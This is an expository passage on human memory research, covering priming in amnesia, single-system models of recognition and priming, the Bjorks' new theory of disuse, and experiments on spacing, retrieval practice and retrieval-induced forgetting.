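Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*, looked for the same split in people with normal memory. Twenty-four people saw 96 mostly uncommon words for five seconds each. An hour later they took a recognition test and a word-completion test on half of these words, mixed with an equal number of new ones. Seven days later they took the same tests on the other half. In the completion test they filled in fragments such as A – – A – – IN, whose only solution is ASSASSIN. The table excludes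 results for words that people had already seen in the other test that day.

| | After one hour | After seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Studied words recognized | 78% | 58% |
| New words wrongly accepted | 23% | 33% |
| Fragments of studied words completed | 47% | 46% |
| Fragments of new words completed | 30% | 32% |

The gap between studied and new words shrank from 56 points to 24 in recognition, but only from 17 to 14 in fragment completion. Tulving and colleagues regarded the change in fragment completion as ordinary variation.

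The experimenters told people that some of the words came from the list, so the fragment test was not a purely indirect test. But if people had relied on recollection to complete the fragments, their scores should have fallen along with recognition.

Tulving and colleagues also compared the two tests word by word. When the recognition test came first, an hour after study, people completed 65 per cent of the fragments for studied words they had just recognized and 63 per cent for those they had just called new. So whether people recognized a word was almost unrelated to whether they completed its fragment.

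The 63 per cent includes priming from the recognition test, which had just shown people the whole word. That test alone raised completion of new words from 31 per cent to 54. The fair comparison is therefore with new words that people had correctly called new, of which they completed 54 per cent. Seeing a word in the original list an hour before still added about 8 points, even though people did not recognize it.

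Some priming lasts far longer than a week. Mitchell (2006), in *Nonconscious Priming After 17 Years*, mailed fragments of pictures to people who had seen the complete pictures for one to three seconds in a laboratory 17 years earlier. They identified more of these fragments than fragments of new pictures, while people who had never seen any of the pictures did equally well on both sets. Those who said they had no memory of taking part in the laboratory session also showed priming.

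*Replication and extension of long-term implicit memory* (2018) reports a smaller follow-up, with 14 people and delays of 11 to 14 years. They showed priming for fragments of pictures and words, but none when they completed word stems or named members of a category. The four who had forgotten the first session showed priming similar to that of the other ten, but four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

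The difference between stems and fragments also appeared in the shorter experiments, where priming with stems disappeared within two hours but priming with fragments was still present after a week. Each stem fits about ten words, any of which could come to mind first, so a small lasting advantage for the studied word might not show. If so, a trace may remain after priming on one test has disappeared.

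Explicit memory can also last this long. In *Very Long-Lasting Priming in Picture Naming*, people named old pictures faster than new ones after delays of 6 to 48 weeks, and their recognition was also above chance. Neuroscience News' *Our Amazing Ability to Recognize Images Seen Briefly 10 Years Later* (2017) reports evidence of recognition after about a decade.

### How much of the experience survives

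A person who completes A – – A – – IN because "assassin" was on last week's list has kept something from that list, but less than Tulving and Pearlstone's students had kept when they recalled "bomb" from the cue "weapons". Those students had to know that the word came from the list. Someone completing a fragment only needs the word to come to mind more easily, and they knew the word long before the experiment. Studying it might have made an existing memory of "assassin" easier to retrieve without leaving any record of the study session.

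One way to test this is to look for priming of something people could not have known beforehand, such as an arbitrary link between two words. In an experiment reported in *Impaired priming of new associations in amnesia* (1989), patients with amnesia and healthy people read sentences such as "A bell was hanging over the baby's cradle", and later completed word stems with the first word that came to mind. If people complete the stem of "cradle" more often when "bell" appears beside it, they must have kept the connection between the two. The patients showed impaired priming for these connections. In healthy people, priming for single words appeared whether or not they had noticed that the answers came from the study list, but priming for new pairings appeared only in those who had noticed.

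Amnesic patients also seem to lose the common theme of a set of words. In *Impaired Implicit Memory for Gist Information in Amnesia*, Verfaellie, Page and colleagues had people study groups of words, each related to a theme word that was not on the list. Patients showed normal priming for the words they had studied, but their memory for the theme words was impaired even when nobody asked them to remember anything.

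Priming can also depend on an item's physical form. Several experimenters found that it shrank or disappeared when people heard a word at study and saw it at test, or when the word's visual format changed between the two. Tulving and colleagues took this as a reason to doubt that study simply activates a word's entry in general knowledge, since that activation should not depend on how the word looked. Later researchers have disputed some of the results with spoken and written words.

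These experiments suggest that patients with amnesia still show effects of having seen individual words and pictures, but lose much of what tied them together on that occasion. The tests measure only what patients show, so they cannot rule out a fuller record that none of them reached. *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia* (2006) called the argument between storage and retrieval accounts a stalemate. It challenged supporters of a retrieval deficit to say whether their view could be falsified, and supporters of a storage deficit to say whether anyone could prove a memory absent. Experimenters have since approached the question in mice by reactivating cells that were active during learning.

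The same caution applies to savings. H. M.'s savings on the puzzle do not show that he remembered learning it. When a woman quickly relearns her childhood telephone number, the memory trace that speeds her relearning may not be the one she would need to recall the number.

### Separate systems or different processing

Most researchers explain these results by supposing that the brain has more than one memory system. In a widely held version, explicit memory depends on the medial temporal lobes, the region around the hippocampus, while priming depends on areas of the cortex that process sights and sounds. Amnesia damages only the first system. If this is right, researchers can't tell from priming whether the episode is still stored, because a different system would have stored it.

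*Models of Recognition, Repetition Priming, and Fluency* (Berry, Shanks and colleagues, 2012) reviews the evidence for this view but argues against it. The most striking case is a patient known as E. P., whose recognition was consistently at chance although his priming was comparable to that of healthy people. People with damage to the right occipital lobe, at the back of the brain, have shown the opposite pattern, with poor visual priming but fairly normal recognition. It is hard to explain both patterns by a difference in difficulty between the two tests. Other researchers have questioned the occipital evidence, however.

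A rival explanation is that tests differ in the kind of processing they require, and people do well when they process an item at the test much as they did at study. Completing a fragment depends mainly on what a word looks like, while recalling it depends more on what it means. In 1983 Larry Jacoby had people either read the word "cold" or produce it as the opposite of "hot". Reading it led to more priming when they later had to identify the word, presumably because only the readers had seen it, while producing it led to better recognition memory.

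The processing view can also explain why instructions matter. In *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Implicit and Explicit Tests*, people saw fragments of words or pictures. When they only had to complete or identify the fragments, studying an item more than once made no difference, and neither did studying it in the other form, such as a word when the test showed a picture. Both helped when other people used the fragments as cues for recall. The cues were the same, but people trying to remember made more use of meaning.

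Amnesia is harder for this view to explain. Patients who had studied members of a category were as likely as controls to give those members when later asked to name some. The category name does not look like the words, so this priming must have involved their meaning. If patients had simply lost the use of meaning, they should have failed this test and every other test that depends on it.

In Jacoby's version of the processing view, priming and recollection reflect different aspects of memory for the same whole episode, and the cues at the test determine which aspect appears. A patient who shows priming would therefore still have a memory of the episode in storage. The poor results with new associations count against this, at least as a general claim about amnesia.

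### One memory measured by two tests

Christopher Berry, David Shanks and their colleagues think that a single source of memory may be enough. In their model, every item at the test has a strength, f, which varies from item to item. New items have an average strength of 0, and studied items have a higher average, µ. A person calls an item old if

f + e₁ > C

where e₁ is random noise and C is the amount of evidence the person requires. The same strength affects how soon the person can identify a picture as it becomes more complete:

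stage of identification = b − sf + e₂

Here b is the stage at which people usually identify a new item, s is how much strength helps, and e₂ is a separate source of noise. People can identify a stronger item from less of the picture.

In *A Single-System Account of the Relationship Between Priming, Recognition, and Fluency*, Berry, Shanks and Henson (2008) applied the model to several results, including priming for words that people fail to recognize, which seems to require two sources of memory. Suppose that µ is 1, C is 0.5, and f and e₁ each have a variance of 0.5. Some studied items will then fall below C because e₁ happens to be low, even though their strength is quite high. The average strength of studied items that people call new is 0.43, against −0.25 for new items correctly called new. This difference of 0.68 produces priming for unrecognized items that is about two-thirds as large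 as the priming for all items together.

The word-by-word results of Tulving and colleagues are harder for this model to explain, because stronger items should be both easier to recognize and easier to complete. Berry and colleagues answer that the connection between recognition and completion may be too weak to see. Solving a fragment depends mostly on things other than memory, such as which letters remain, and many of the experiments that reported no connection were too small to detect a weak one.

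Berry, Kessels and colleagues make a similar argument about amnesia in *A Single-System Model Predicts Recognition Memory and Repetition Priming in Amnesia*. They tested 24 patients with Korsakoff's syndrome and 24 controls of similar age and estimated intelligence. Participants looked at photographs of 40 objects and decided whether each object was larger than a shoebox. At the test they saw these objects and 40 new ones. Each picture began with about 30 of its 400 squares visible, and more appeared until the participant could identify the object. Participants then judged whether they had seen the object earlier.

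The patients were worse than the controls at recognition, as expected, and they also showed less priming. Both groups identified an object earlier when they went on to call it old, whether or not it was old. Priming was smaller among objects that people called new than among all objects, as the model predicts.

One reason so many other studies had found normal priming may be that priming is hard to measure precisely. When Berry and colleagues split each person's trials into halves, scores on the two halves correlated at 0.91 for recognition and 0.56 for priming. With a noisier measure, a real difference between patients and controls can easily go undetected. The gap between these correlations exaggerates the problem, though, because combining two groups that differ greatly in recognition produces a high correlation. Among the controls alone, the correlations were 0.50 for recognition and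 0.58 for priming.

Another reason may be that patients are slower in general. Suppose controls identify new words in 1,000 milliseconds and old ones in 900, while patients take 1,500 and 1,400. Both groups gain 100 milliseconds, but that is 10 per cent for the controls and under 7 per cent for the patients. Arne Ostergaard found that patients showed less priming than controls once he allowed for such differences, though his interpretation is disputed.

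Explicit memory could also explain why the Korsakoff patients showed a smaller priming effect. Controls who remembered a guitar from the first stage may have used that memory to identify its fragments, which would have given them an advantage over patients even if implicit memory were normal in both groups. Asking for a recognition judgement straight after each identification could also link the identification and recognition scores, since people might call a picture old because they had identified it easily.

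Berry and colleagues compared their single-system model with two others that had separate strengths for recognition and priming, and it did better than both. In one of these, the two strengths were unrelated, and its failure is good evidence against complete independence. In the other, the strengths could be correlated, so it can reproduce anything the single-system model can. The single-system model did better than this one because it is simpler, so the comparison cannot show that there is only one system. In later experiments with healthy adults, priming was larger for items whose source people remembered correctly, which fits either a single strength or two correlated ones.

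A variable that improved recognition while reducing priming would be stronger evidence for separate systems, since noise alone would not reverse an effect. Voss and Gonsalves reported in 2010 that study duration had opposite effects on recognition and priming. Berry, Ward and Shanks (2017), in *Does Study Duration Have Opposite Effects on Recognition and Repetition Priming*, accept that robust evidence of this kind would count against their model.

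Priming without recognition would also count against it, but this has been hard to produce in healthy people. Several experimenters tried to prevent recognition by distracting people during study. Some reported that priming survived, but attempts to repeat their results failed. Even with an indirect test, it is hard to be sure that nobody remembered. *Implicit effect of visual long-term memory for nonverbal objects on recognition judgment* reports lasting effects of earlier exposure to objects, but notes that explicit memory might have produced them.

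E. P. is still the hardest case for a single system. If his studied items were on average no stronger than new ones, the model predicts chance recognition and no priming, but he showed about as much priming as healthy people. Berry and colleagues can reply that a patient who scores at chance may still have a very small amount of memory, but that would explain slight priming better than normal priming. For most other patients, a weaker memory of the ordinary kind remains a serious possibility, in which case their amnesia would be mainly a loss of strength in what they stored.

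## The new theory of disuse, 1992

Robert and Elizabeth Bjork gave each item two strengths, storage strength and retrieval strength, to explain cases in which how well people know something differs from how easily they recall it. Bjork Lab's examples include forgetting the address of a childhood home, sometimes failing to recall in an exam a fact recalled repeatedly the day before, and recalling something after an earlier failure. Berry and colleagues later tried to explain recognition and priming with one strength per item.

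The Bjorks set out the theory in "A New Theory of Disuse and an Old Theory of Stimulus Fluctuation", a chapter in a 1992 volume honouring Estes, and have restated its assumptions many times since. In these restatements they say which quantities rise and fall together, but not by how much. Bjork (2014), in *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning*, says the theory is not a process model, meaning it does not specify the mechanism behind the changes.

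### What each strength does

The Bjorks assume that retrieval strength, which depends on the cues currently present, alone determines the probability of recall. Storage strength, which Bjork also describes as how "entrenched" an item is among everything else in memory, has no direct effect on recall.

In the theory, study and practice increase storage strength, and nothing reduces it. The amount a person can store also has no practical limit, so new learning never has to push old learning out. Bjork (1988) had already called long-term storage "essentially unlimited" in *Retrieval Practice and the Maintenance of Knowledge*. He observed that when people cannot recall something they once knew, a cue or a recognition test will usually show that it is still in memory.

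Permanent storage would explain both this and savings, but neither requires so strong an assumption, because a trace that faded very slowly would have the same effects for many years. Researchers still dispute whether people ever lose what they have stored.

### A limit on retrieval

If storage strength never falls, forgetting must have some other cause. The Bjorks assume that people have a limited capacity for retrieval, so making some items more accessible makes others less so. In the 1992 chapter, they write that an item loses accessibility because the person learns and practises other items, not because of the "mere passage of time". The independent researcher Andy Matuschak quotes the passage in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition rather than time*.

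Items that share a cue compete with each other. Bjork and colleagues explain that retrieving one item raises its retrieval strength and lowers that of the others. For example, each time a woman who has just moved gives someone her new telephone number, the new number becomes easier to recall and the old one becomes harder to recall.

Matuschak comments that the chapter asserts this without empirical support. That is a little harsh, since the Bjorks could draw on decades of research into interference, including Underwood's work on earlier lists. But that research shows only that other learning causes a good deal of forgetting. It doesn't rule out other causes or show that retrieval has a fixed capacity. That idea seems to come from the 1988 paper, in which Bjork inferred a limit on retrieval without having measured it. He argued that losing access to old information is useful because it makes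 newer information easier to retrieve, and that this view requires such a limit.

### How the two strengths affect each other

Hull and Estes had already separated learning from performance. Bjork wrote in 2001 that the new theory added rules for how an item's current storage and retrieval strengths affect its later gains and losses in strength.

In the theory, the greater an item's storage strength, the more slowly it loses retrieval strength and the faster it regains it. A man's home address therefore stays accessible longer than his hotel room number, and if he forgets both, a single reminder restores more retrieval strength to the address.

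This rule can also explain a regularity that Adolf Jost described in 1897. If two associations are equally strong now, the older one will weaken more slowly. On the Bjorks' assumptions, the older association has had more time to lose accessibility, so if it is still as easy to recall as the newer one, it probably has more storage strength and will therefore fade more slowly.

The other, less intuitive rule is that the higher an item's retrieval strength already is, the less it gains in either strength from further study or practice. Reviewing a fact while it is fresh in the mind teaches very little, but reviewing it after it has become hard to recall teaches much more. High storage strength, by contrast, increases how much study adds to retrieval strength.

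This rule is meant to explain the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material longer when they spread out their study sessions than when they study for the same time in one go. Bjork traces his interest in the idea to his doctoral work at Stanford in the 1960s. Subjects learned pairs of items that were repeated at irregular intervals. In his model, a pair could be in one of four states: not yet learned, in short-term memory, forgotten, or permanently learned. He estimated the probability that a pair still in short-term memory would become permanently learned when it was presented again, and the best estimate was exactly zero. So people had to forget a pair from short-term memory before they could learn anything lasting from seeing it again.

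That estimate depends on a model in which learning is all or nothing. The 1992 assumption is milder, since it says only that people learn less from studying an item that is easy to recall. Bjork reviews several possible reasons:

- The learner's surroundings and state of mind have changed by the second session, so the item becomes connected to a wider range of cues. This is the exchange of elements in Estes's model.
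- Seeing the item again reminds the learner of the first time. The harder this reminding is, the more it helps, provided that it succeeds.
- The learner has to do the mental work again. The psychologist Larry Jacoby gave the example of adding 37, 15 and 12. Someone who gets the same problem a second time straight away will repeat the answer without adding anything.
- When people learn a category from examples, forgetting the details of each example may leave them with what the examples have in common.

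These explanations are compatible, but they can lead to different advice, and the theory leaves the choice between them open. If the benefit comes from a wider range of cues, a student should revise in a new place. If it comes from effort, she should revise when the material has become difficult, wherever she is.

### Retrieving against restudying

The Bjorks also assume that retrieving an item strengthens it more than studying it again does. Bjork contrasts human memory with a tape recorder or a computer, where reading out information leaves it unchanged. When a person recalls a name, it becomes easier to recall next time.

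In 1988 he explained this by treating retrieval as a skill. Recalling a name now helps a person recall it next month to the extent that both acts use the same processes, and being shown the name uses few of them. As evidence, he noted that an early recall test helps much less on a later recognition test than on a later recall test. If retrieval simply strengthened the trace, one might expect it to help both equally. This evidence fits the 1992 theory only if retrieval strength depends on the kind of test as well as the item.

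Bjork also used elementary probability to argue that difficult retrieval teaches more. Suppose people study an item, take a first test T1 without being told the answer, and take a second test T2 a fixed time later. The probability of recall on the second test is

P(T2) = P(T2 given T1) × P(T1) + P(T2 given not T1) × P(not T1)

People who fail the first test hardly ever pass the second, so Bjork drops the last term. (It is only an approximation, since Tulving's subjects sometimes recalled words they had missed on the test before.) This leaves

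P(T2) = P(T2 given T1) × P(T1)

Fewer people pass the first test when it is delayed, so P(T1) falls. Yet experimenters often found that P(T2) rose when they moved the first test from almost immediately after study to a moderate delay. This can only happen if P(T2 given T1) rises by a larger proportion than P(T1) falls. In an invented example, 95 per cent pass an immediate first test and 40 per cent of those successes are repeated later, which gives 38 per cent on the second test. With a delayed first test, only 70 per cent pass, but 60 per cent of those successes are repeated, which gives 42 per cent.

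The later retrieval must have done more good, because the delay could not have raised P(T2) just by weeding out weakly learned items. That selection would leave the items people would have recalled later anyway, which would raise P(T2 given T1) but not the number recalled in the end. Bjork concluded that each retrieval should ideally come just before the person would lose access to the item. A later attempt will probably fail, and a failed attempt without feedback teaches little.

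### Disuse in 1914 and in 1992

Thorndike and the Bjorks agree that people lose the ability to recall what they do not use. Thorndike thought the connection itself weakens, whereas the Bjorks think it keeps its full storage strength and only becomes harder to access. Thorndike blamed the lack of practice, but the Bjorks blame the practice that other items receive in the meantime. Their theory therefore avoids McGeoch's objection that time does nothing by itself, and they would expect Robinson's result that people forget numbers faster when they study more of them.

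McGeoch's other objection was that forgotten responses sometimes come back. Bjork applies the theory to this problem in his 2001 chapter. People who learn chair–tree after chair–dog have to suppress "dog" whenever it comes to mind, which lowers its retrieval strength. But thinking of it is also a kind of practice, so its storage strength may go up. By the end of the second list, "tree" is easier to recall, but "dog" is better stored. Access to "tree" then fades faster, and "dog" may eventually become easier to recall.

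Melton and Irwin had concluded the opposite, that people unlearn "dog" when it comes back to mind unwanted.

Bjork's explanation works better for relative recovery than for absolute recovery. Because "dog" fades more slowly, it can overtake "tree", but slower fading cannot make "dog" easier to recall than it was an hour ago. Bjork says theorists find this absolute improvement hard to explain. The limit on retrieval might help explain the improvement if "tree" frees some capacity for "dog" as it fades, but the theory does not specify how much.

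### Why losing access might be useful

The Bjorks regard forgetting as a useful feature of memory. In *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, Storm, Bjork and Bjork quote William James, who wrote in 1890 that "forgetting is as important a function as recollecting."

In the new theory of disuse, losing access to memories is useful because storage is unlimited. A man who has had six telephone numbers still has all six in memory. If they were all equally accessible, he would have to sort through them whenever someone asked for his number, and he would sometimes give the wrong one. Losing access to the five old numbers makes him faster and more accurate with the current one. He doesn't have to decide which numbers to forget, because using the current number makes the old ones less accessible. Bjork and colleagues add that information a person retrieves now is likely to be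 needed again, so it makes sense for it to be easier to retrieve than its competitors.

Erasing the old numbers would also prevent confusion, but keeping them in storage makes the loss reversible. If the man moves back to a former home and gets his old number again, he will become fluent with it sooner than with a new one.

The argument is reasonable where past use is a good guide to future need, as with telephone numbers. It is weaker for things that people seldom use but badly need, such as emergency procedures. Bjork argues that the gradual return of older memories is also adaptive, but some of his own examples show that it can cause problems. Soldiers well trained on new equipment may go back to the procedures for the old equipment as time passes, particularly under stress. Athletes may find that bad habits they had overcome return after a long break.

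Showing that an arrangement would be useful does not show that memory has it. Keeping everything forever is worthwhile only if storage takes almost no resources, and the Bjorks assume that it does.

### A worked example

The following equations, which do not come from the Bjorks, illustrate how the assumptions can work together. Let S be an item's storage strength and R its retrieval strength, which here is also the probability of recall. Both start at 0 for a new item.

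1. Each study session first adds 1 − R to S. The easier the item is to recall, the less storage strength it gains.
2. The session then moves R towards 1, closing a fraction S/(1 + S) of the gap. The better stored the item is, the more its retrieval strength recovers.
3. Over a delay of t time units, R is multiplied by exp(−t/(1 + S)). The better stored the item is, the more slowly it becomes inaccessible.

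The first session raises storage strength (S) from 0 to 1 and retrieval strength (R) from 0 to 0.50, halfway to its maximum of 1. One learner studies again immediately. Her S rises by 1 − 0.50, to 1.50, and her R rises by 1.5/2.5, or 60 per cent, of the remaining gap, to 0.80.

Another learner waits two time units. Her R falls to 0.50 × exp(−2/2), or 0.18. Because she has forgotten more, the second session adds more to S, which rises by 0.82 to 1.82. R then closes about 64 per cent of the gap between 0.18 and 1, reaching 0.71.

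| | Back to back: S | Back to back: R | Two units apart: S | Two units apart: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first study | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Just before the second | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Just after the second | 1.50 | 0.80 | 1.82 | 0.71 |
| Ten units later | 1.50 | 0.015 | 1.82 | 0.020 |
| After one further study | 2.49 | 0.72 | 2.80 | 0.74 |

Immediately after the second session, the learner who studied back to back leads by 0.80 to 0.71. Her lead disappears after about 2.7 time units, and after ten units she trails by 0.015 to 0.020. If she judged the two methods by how easily the item came to mind when she finished studying, she would choose the worse one for a much later test. In Bjork and Bjork (2011), Elizabeth Bjork says she became interested in the subject because of students who had done badly and told her how hard they had studied.

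After ten units, both learners would almost always fail to recall the item, and a recall test would barely distinguish them from someone who had never seen it. One more study session reveals the difference, raising the spaced item to 0.74 and the item studied back to back to 0.72, while a new item reaches only 0.50. The spaced item's advantage over the new one represents savings in this example, and most of it comes from having studied the item twice, whether or not the sessions were spaced.

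The example also shows that repetition without forgetting adds little storage strength. As R approaches 1, each session adds less to S. However many times the first learner repeats the item without a break, S will never rise above about 1.82, a level the second learner reaches in two sessions. Many repetitions would still be useful, because they would bring R close to 1.

The equations leave out much of the theory. They make R fall with time, but the Bjorks attribute the loss to other learning, so t would be better understood as the amount the person learns and practises in between. They describe a single item, with no competitors and no limit on retrieval. They omit cues, although the Bjorks define retrieval strength relative to the cues present, and they do not distinguish retrieving an item from studying it again.

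In the example, the equations also wrongly predict that a longer gap between the sessions always improves the result if the final test comes more than three time units after the second session. With a test ten units later, R would rise from 0.020 towards 0.024 as the gap grew without limit. *Optimizing Distributed Practice* reports two experiments in which test scores rose sharply as the gap lengthened, but then gradually declined. Bjork's suggestion that reminding helps only if it succeeds might explain the decline, because after a very long gap the learner may not connect the second session with the first. The equations would need an extra term to represent this.

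### Which assumptions can be tested

The assumption that recall depends on retrieval strength alone is close to a definition, because retrieval strength is measured only by performance on a memory test. A low score means that retrieval strength was low under those conditions, so no recall score could contradict the assumption.

The claim that storage is permanent is empirical, but it is hard to test by itself. If a woman relearned her childhood telephone number no faster than a stranger's number, the Bjorks could say that she had never learned it very well. That explanation would be harder to defend if she had used the number for ten years, but they could still say that the relearning task had not provided the right cues.

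The limit on retrieval is partly testable. Experimenters can check whether practising some items makes related items harder to recall, but they cannot add up the retrieval strengths of everything a person knows to see whether the total stays the same. They also cannot show that time alone has no effect, because no waking interval is free of other learning, as MacLeod noted about decay.

A more distinctive prediction is that, other things being equal, the most accessible items should lose the most when a person retrieves their competitors. Bjork and colleagues point out that some older models predict the opposite. In those models, an item's chance of retrieval is its share of the total strength attached to the cue. Experimenters have tested the theory's prediction with retrieval-induced forgetting, which is poorer recall of some items after a person has retrieved related ones.

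The theory's easiest claim to test is that people learn more from retrieving material than from restudying it. An experimenter can test one group on the material, have another group study it again, and later compare how much each group remembers. This comparison does not depend on any particular idea of strength, so a positive result would be compatible with many other theories.

The rules connecting the two strengths are central to the theory. They predict that an item that is harder to recall than another can later become easier to recall, as the spaced item does in the worked example. A theory in which a single strength determined both an item's current recall and its rate of loss would not predict this. Two items that were equally easy to recall today would remain so, and an item that was behind could catch up with another but never overtake it.

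However, experimenters usually observe averages over many items, and averages can cross even if each item has only one strength. Suppose every item on one list is moderately strong, while half the items on another list are very strong and half are too weak to recall. People recall all of the first list today and half of the second. If every item then loses the same amount of strength, they may later recall none of the first list but still half of the second.

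Even a genuine crossing would not favour the Bjorks' theory over Estes's, because his model predicts the same advantage for delayed retraining. Bjork compares storage strength, roughly, to the proportion of all Estes's elements that have a connection. But extinction can reduce that proportion, whereas nothing reduces storage strength in the Bjorks' theory. Mensink and Raaijmakers also explain changes in recall over time by changes in context, but their model uses equations, so it can be tested on the size of an effect as well as its direction, while the Bjorks' rules can be tested only on the direction.

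To test the claim that poor access makes study more effective, an experimenter has to make some items harder to recall without changing how well people have learned them, and then have everyone study all the items again. It is difficult to show that storage strength stayed the same. In his 2001 chapter, Bjork uses recognition as evidence that it did. People told to forget a list they have just studied later recall less of it but recognize its items as well as ever, so he infers that the instruction affected only access. The inference is plausible, but a recognition test also measures accessibility, using the item itself as a very good cue.

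## Testing the theory with spacing, retrieval practice and relearning

Nobody can measure storage strength directly, so experimenters look for patterns of recall that the Bjorks' two strengths would produce. A result favours their theory only if a simpler theory would not predict it. The main rival is a theory like Estes's, in which an item has a single kind of strength and recall also varies because the cues around the person change.

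### Spacing over weeks and months

According to the Bjorks, people learn more from a second study session when the material has become harder to recall. Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, tested spacing over unusually long periods. In their online study, 1,354 people learned 32 obscure facts, for example that Norway eats more spicy Mexican food than any other European country. In the first session, they answered questions until they had got each one right once. After a gap of between three minutes and 105 days, they went through the questions twice more and saw the correct answer each time. They took a final test 7, 35, 70 or 350 days later. Each person had one of 26 combinations of gap and delay.

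| Delay before the final test | Best gap tested, for recall | Best gap estimated from fitted curves | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 day | 3 days | 10% |
| 35 days | 11 days | 8 days | 59% |
| 70 days | 21 days | 12 days | 111% |
| 350 days | 21 days | 27 days | 77% |

Overall, the best gap improved recall by 64 per cent and scores on a multiple-choice test by 26 per cent, without extra study time. At every delay, recall first rose and then fell as the gap lengthened. Many people dropped out of the longer conditions, but they did not differ detectably from the others in age, gender or what they already knew.

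Students in ordinary classes also benefit from spacing. Mawson and Kang (2025), in *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning*, combined 31 results from 22 reports and found an average advantage of d = 0.54, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.77. With an advantage of that size, a typical student who spaced their study would do better than about 70 per cent of those who did it all at once. Mawson and Kang did not formally assess the studies for bias. Some studies also tested the spaced group sooner after its last session than the other group, but leaving these out made little difference to the result.

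The Bjorks' theory can explain the benefit of spacing, but so can many others. Cepeda and colleagues found a more distinctive result. When tested after 7 days, people who had waited one day between sessions recalled more than people who had waited 21 days, but after 350 days they recalled less. A theory with a single strength would not predict such a reversal for any one fact, but averages over many facts can still reverse, so this evidence is suggestive at best. Also, the statistical tests compared the best gap with no gap, so they do not establish that this reversal is reliable.

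The decline after long gaps is harder for the Bjorks to explain. If people learn more from material that they have nearly forgotten, a 105-day gap should have been better than a 21-day gap for a test almost a year later, but it was worse. People saw the right answers in the second session, so they had a chance to learn even the facts they had completely forgotten.

The size of the decline varies between experiments. In the first experiment in *Optimizing Distributed Practice*, students learned 40 Swahili words over two sessions and took a test ten days after the second. Recall was 34 per cent better when the sessions were one day apart than when they were five minutes apart, a statistically significant improvement. It then fell by 11 per cent as the gap lengthened to 14 days, but this decline was not statistically significant.

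### Varied cues and reminding

Estes's model predicts a benefit from spacing without a separate storage strength, because a delayed second session connects the item to a wider range of cues. Psychologists call this explanation encoding variability. Its simplest form also fails to predict the decline, because a longer gap always means more new cues to connect to the item in the second session. Cepeda and colleagues thought later versions might fit their data.

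If a wider range of contexts is all that matters, spacing should also help people remember at least one of two unrelated words studied once each. Words further apart in a list have more distinct contexts, so the context at the test is more likely to suit at least one of them. *Variation in encoding context benefits item recognition* reports that Ross and Landauer did not find this effect. Lohnas and colleagues challenged their conclusion in 2011 with several sets of data.

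Encoding variability also limits how much a second session can add. Suppose one session gives someone a 40 per cent chance of recalling a fact later. If two sessions act as independent chances, both will fail 36 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so recall cannot exceed 64 per cent. *What makes distributed practice effective* (2010) argues that recall can exceed the limit for independent sessions, and attributes this to reminding, in which the second session prompts people to retrieve the first.

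Reminding can also explain why very long gaps are less effective. If p is the chance that the second session reminds the learner of the first, and a successful reminder has a benefit of 1 − p because difficult reminders help more, then the expected benefit is p(1 − p). For instance, p might be 0.9 after a short gap, 0.5 after a moderate gap and 0.1 after a very long gap, which gives expected benefits of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09. In this invented example, as in the Bjorks' theory, difficult retrieval is valuable, but the example needs only one quantity, the accessibility of the first session.

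Varied cues may also contribute to the spacing effect. Butowska-Buczyńska, Kliś and colleagues (2024), in *The role of variable retrieval in effective learning*, found that people learned more from spaced retrieval when they processed the material slightly differently on each attempt. This shows that variety can add to the ordinary spacing effect, though it does not prove that varied cues cause it.

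Some older experiments made people forget more without lengthening the gap between study sessions. Storm and colleagues describe a 1970 study by Robert Bjork and Ted Allen, in which people studied some items and then did an easy or a difficult task with numbers. The difficult task made people forget more, but after studying the items again, those who had done it recalled more on a delayed test. In 1978 Steven Smith, Arthur Glenberg and Robert Bjork found that changing people's surroundings between two study sessions made them forget more of the first session but recall more when later tested in a new place.

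The Bjorks' rule predicts both results. Estes's model predicts the effect of changing surroundings equally well, and it could explain the result of the number task if the difficult version also changed people's mental context more than the easier one did.

### Retrieval compared with restudy

The theory also predicts that people learn more from retrieving an item than from studying it again. In *Items that are Subject to Retrieval-induced Forgetting show Slowed Forgetting over Time*, Meixensperger and Bäuml review evidence that retrieval often has no advantage on a test a few minutes later but has one after a longer delay. In two studies that fitted forgetting curves, people also forgot retrieved items more slowly than restudied ones.

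In the Bjorks' theory, retrieval adds more storage strength than restudying does, and storage strength slows forgetting. A theory with only one kind of strength could predict the same average results in some experiments. Suppose people try to recall a list of words without seeing the answers afterwards. The words they recall become much stronger, while the words they miss gain almost nothing. Restudying strengthens every word a little. The retrieved list then contains more very strong and very weak words than the restudied list, so its average recall may fall more slowly even if every word follows the same rule of forgetting. Showing people the answers after each attempt removes much of this problem.

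### Retrieval that harms related memories

Retrieving an item should also make its competitors less accessible. Anderson, Bjork and Bjork (1994), in *Remembering Can Cause Forgetting*, tested this with an experiment in three phases:

1. People studied pairs such as fruit–orange, with six words in each of eight categories.
2. They practised recalling half the words from half the categories, three times each, from cues such as "fruit" and the letters "or".
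3. Twenty minutes later, they saw each category name and tried to recall all of its words.

Someone who practised "orange" but not "banana" later had more trouble recalling "banana" than words from categories they had not practised at all. This is called retrieval-induced forgetting. Part of it might have occurred during the test, if saying "orange" first interfered with recalling "banana". But the effect remained in another experiment that controlled for the order of recall.

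Anderson and colleagues also compared common members of a category, such as "orange", with uncommon ones, such as "hickory" among trees. If a word's chance of recall is its share of the total strength attached to the cue, as in many older models, practising some members should reduce recall of the unpractised ones more when the words are uncommon. For example, if six common fruits each have a strength of 4 and practice adds 2 to three of them, the total rises from 24 to 30. An unpractised fruit's share falls from 17 to 13 per cent, a loss of one-fifth. If six uncommon trees each have a strength of 1, the same practice raises the total from 6 to 12 and halves an unpractised tree's share.

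The common words were clearly impaired, but the uncommon words showed little impairment. Anderson and colleagues took this as a sign that people suppress competing words during retrieval. The result also fits the new theory of disuse, in which the most accessible competitors should lose the most retrieval strength. It counts against the simple sampling rule that Mensink and Raaijmakers used, though not against every theory with only one kind of strength. In 2009, Jakab and Raaijmakers questioned whether the forgetting depends on competition.

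### Inhibition, blocking or a change of context

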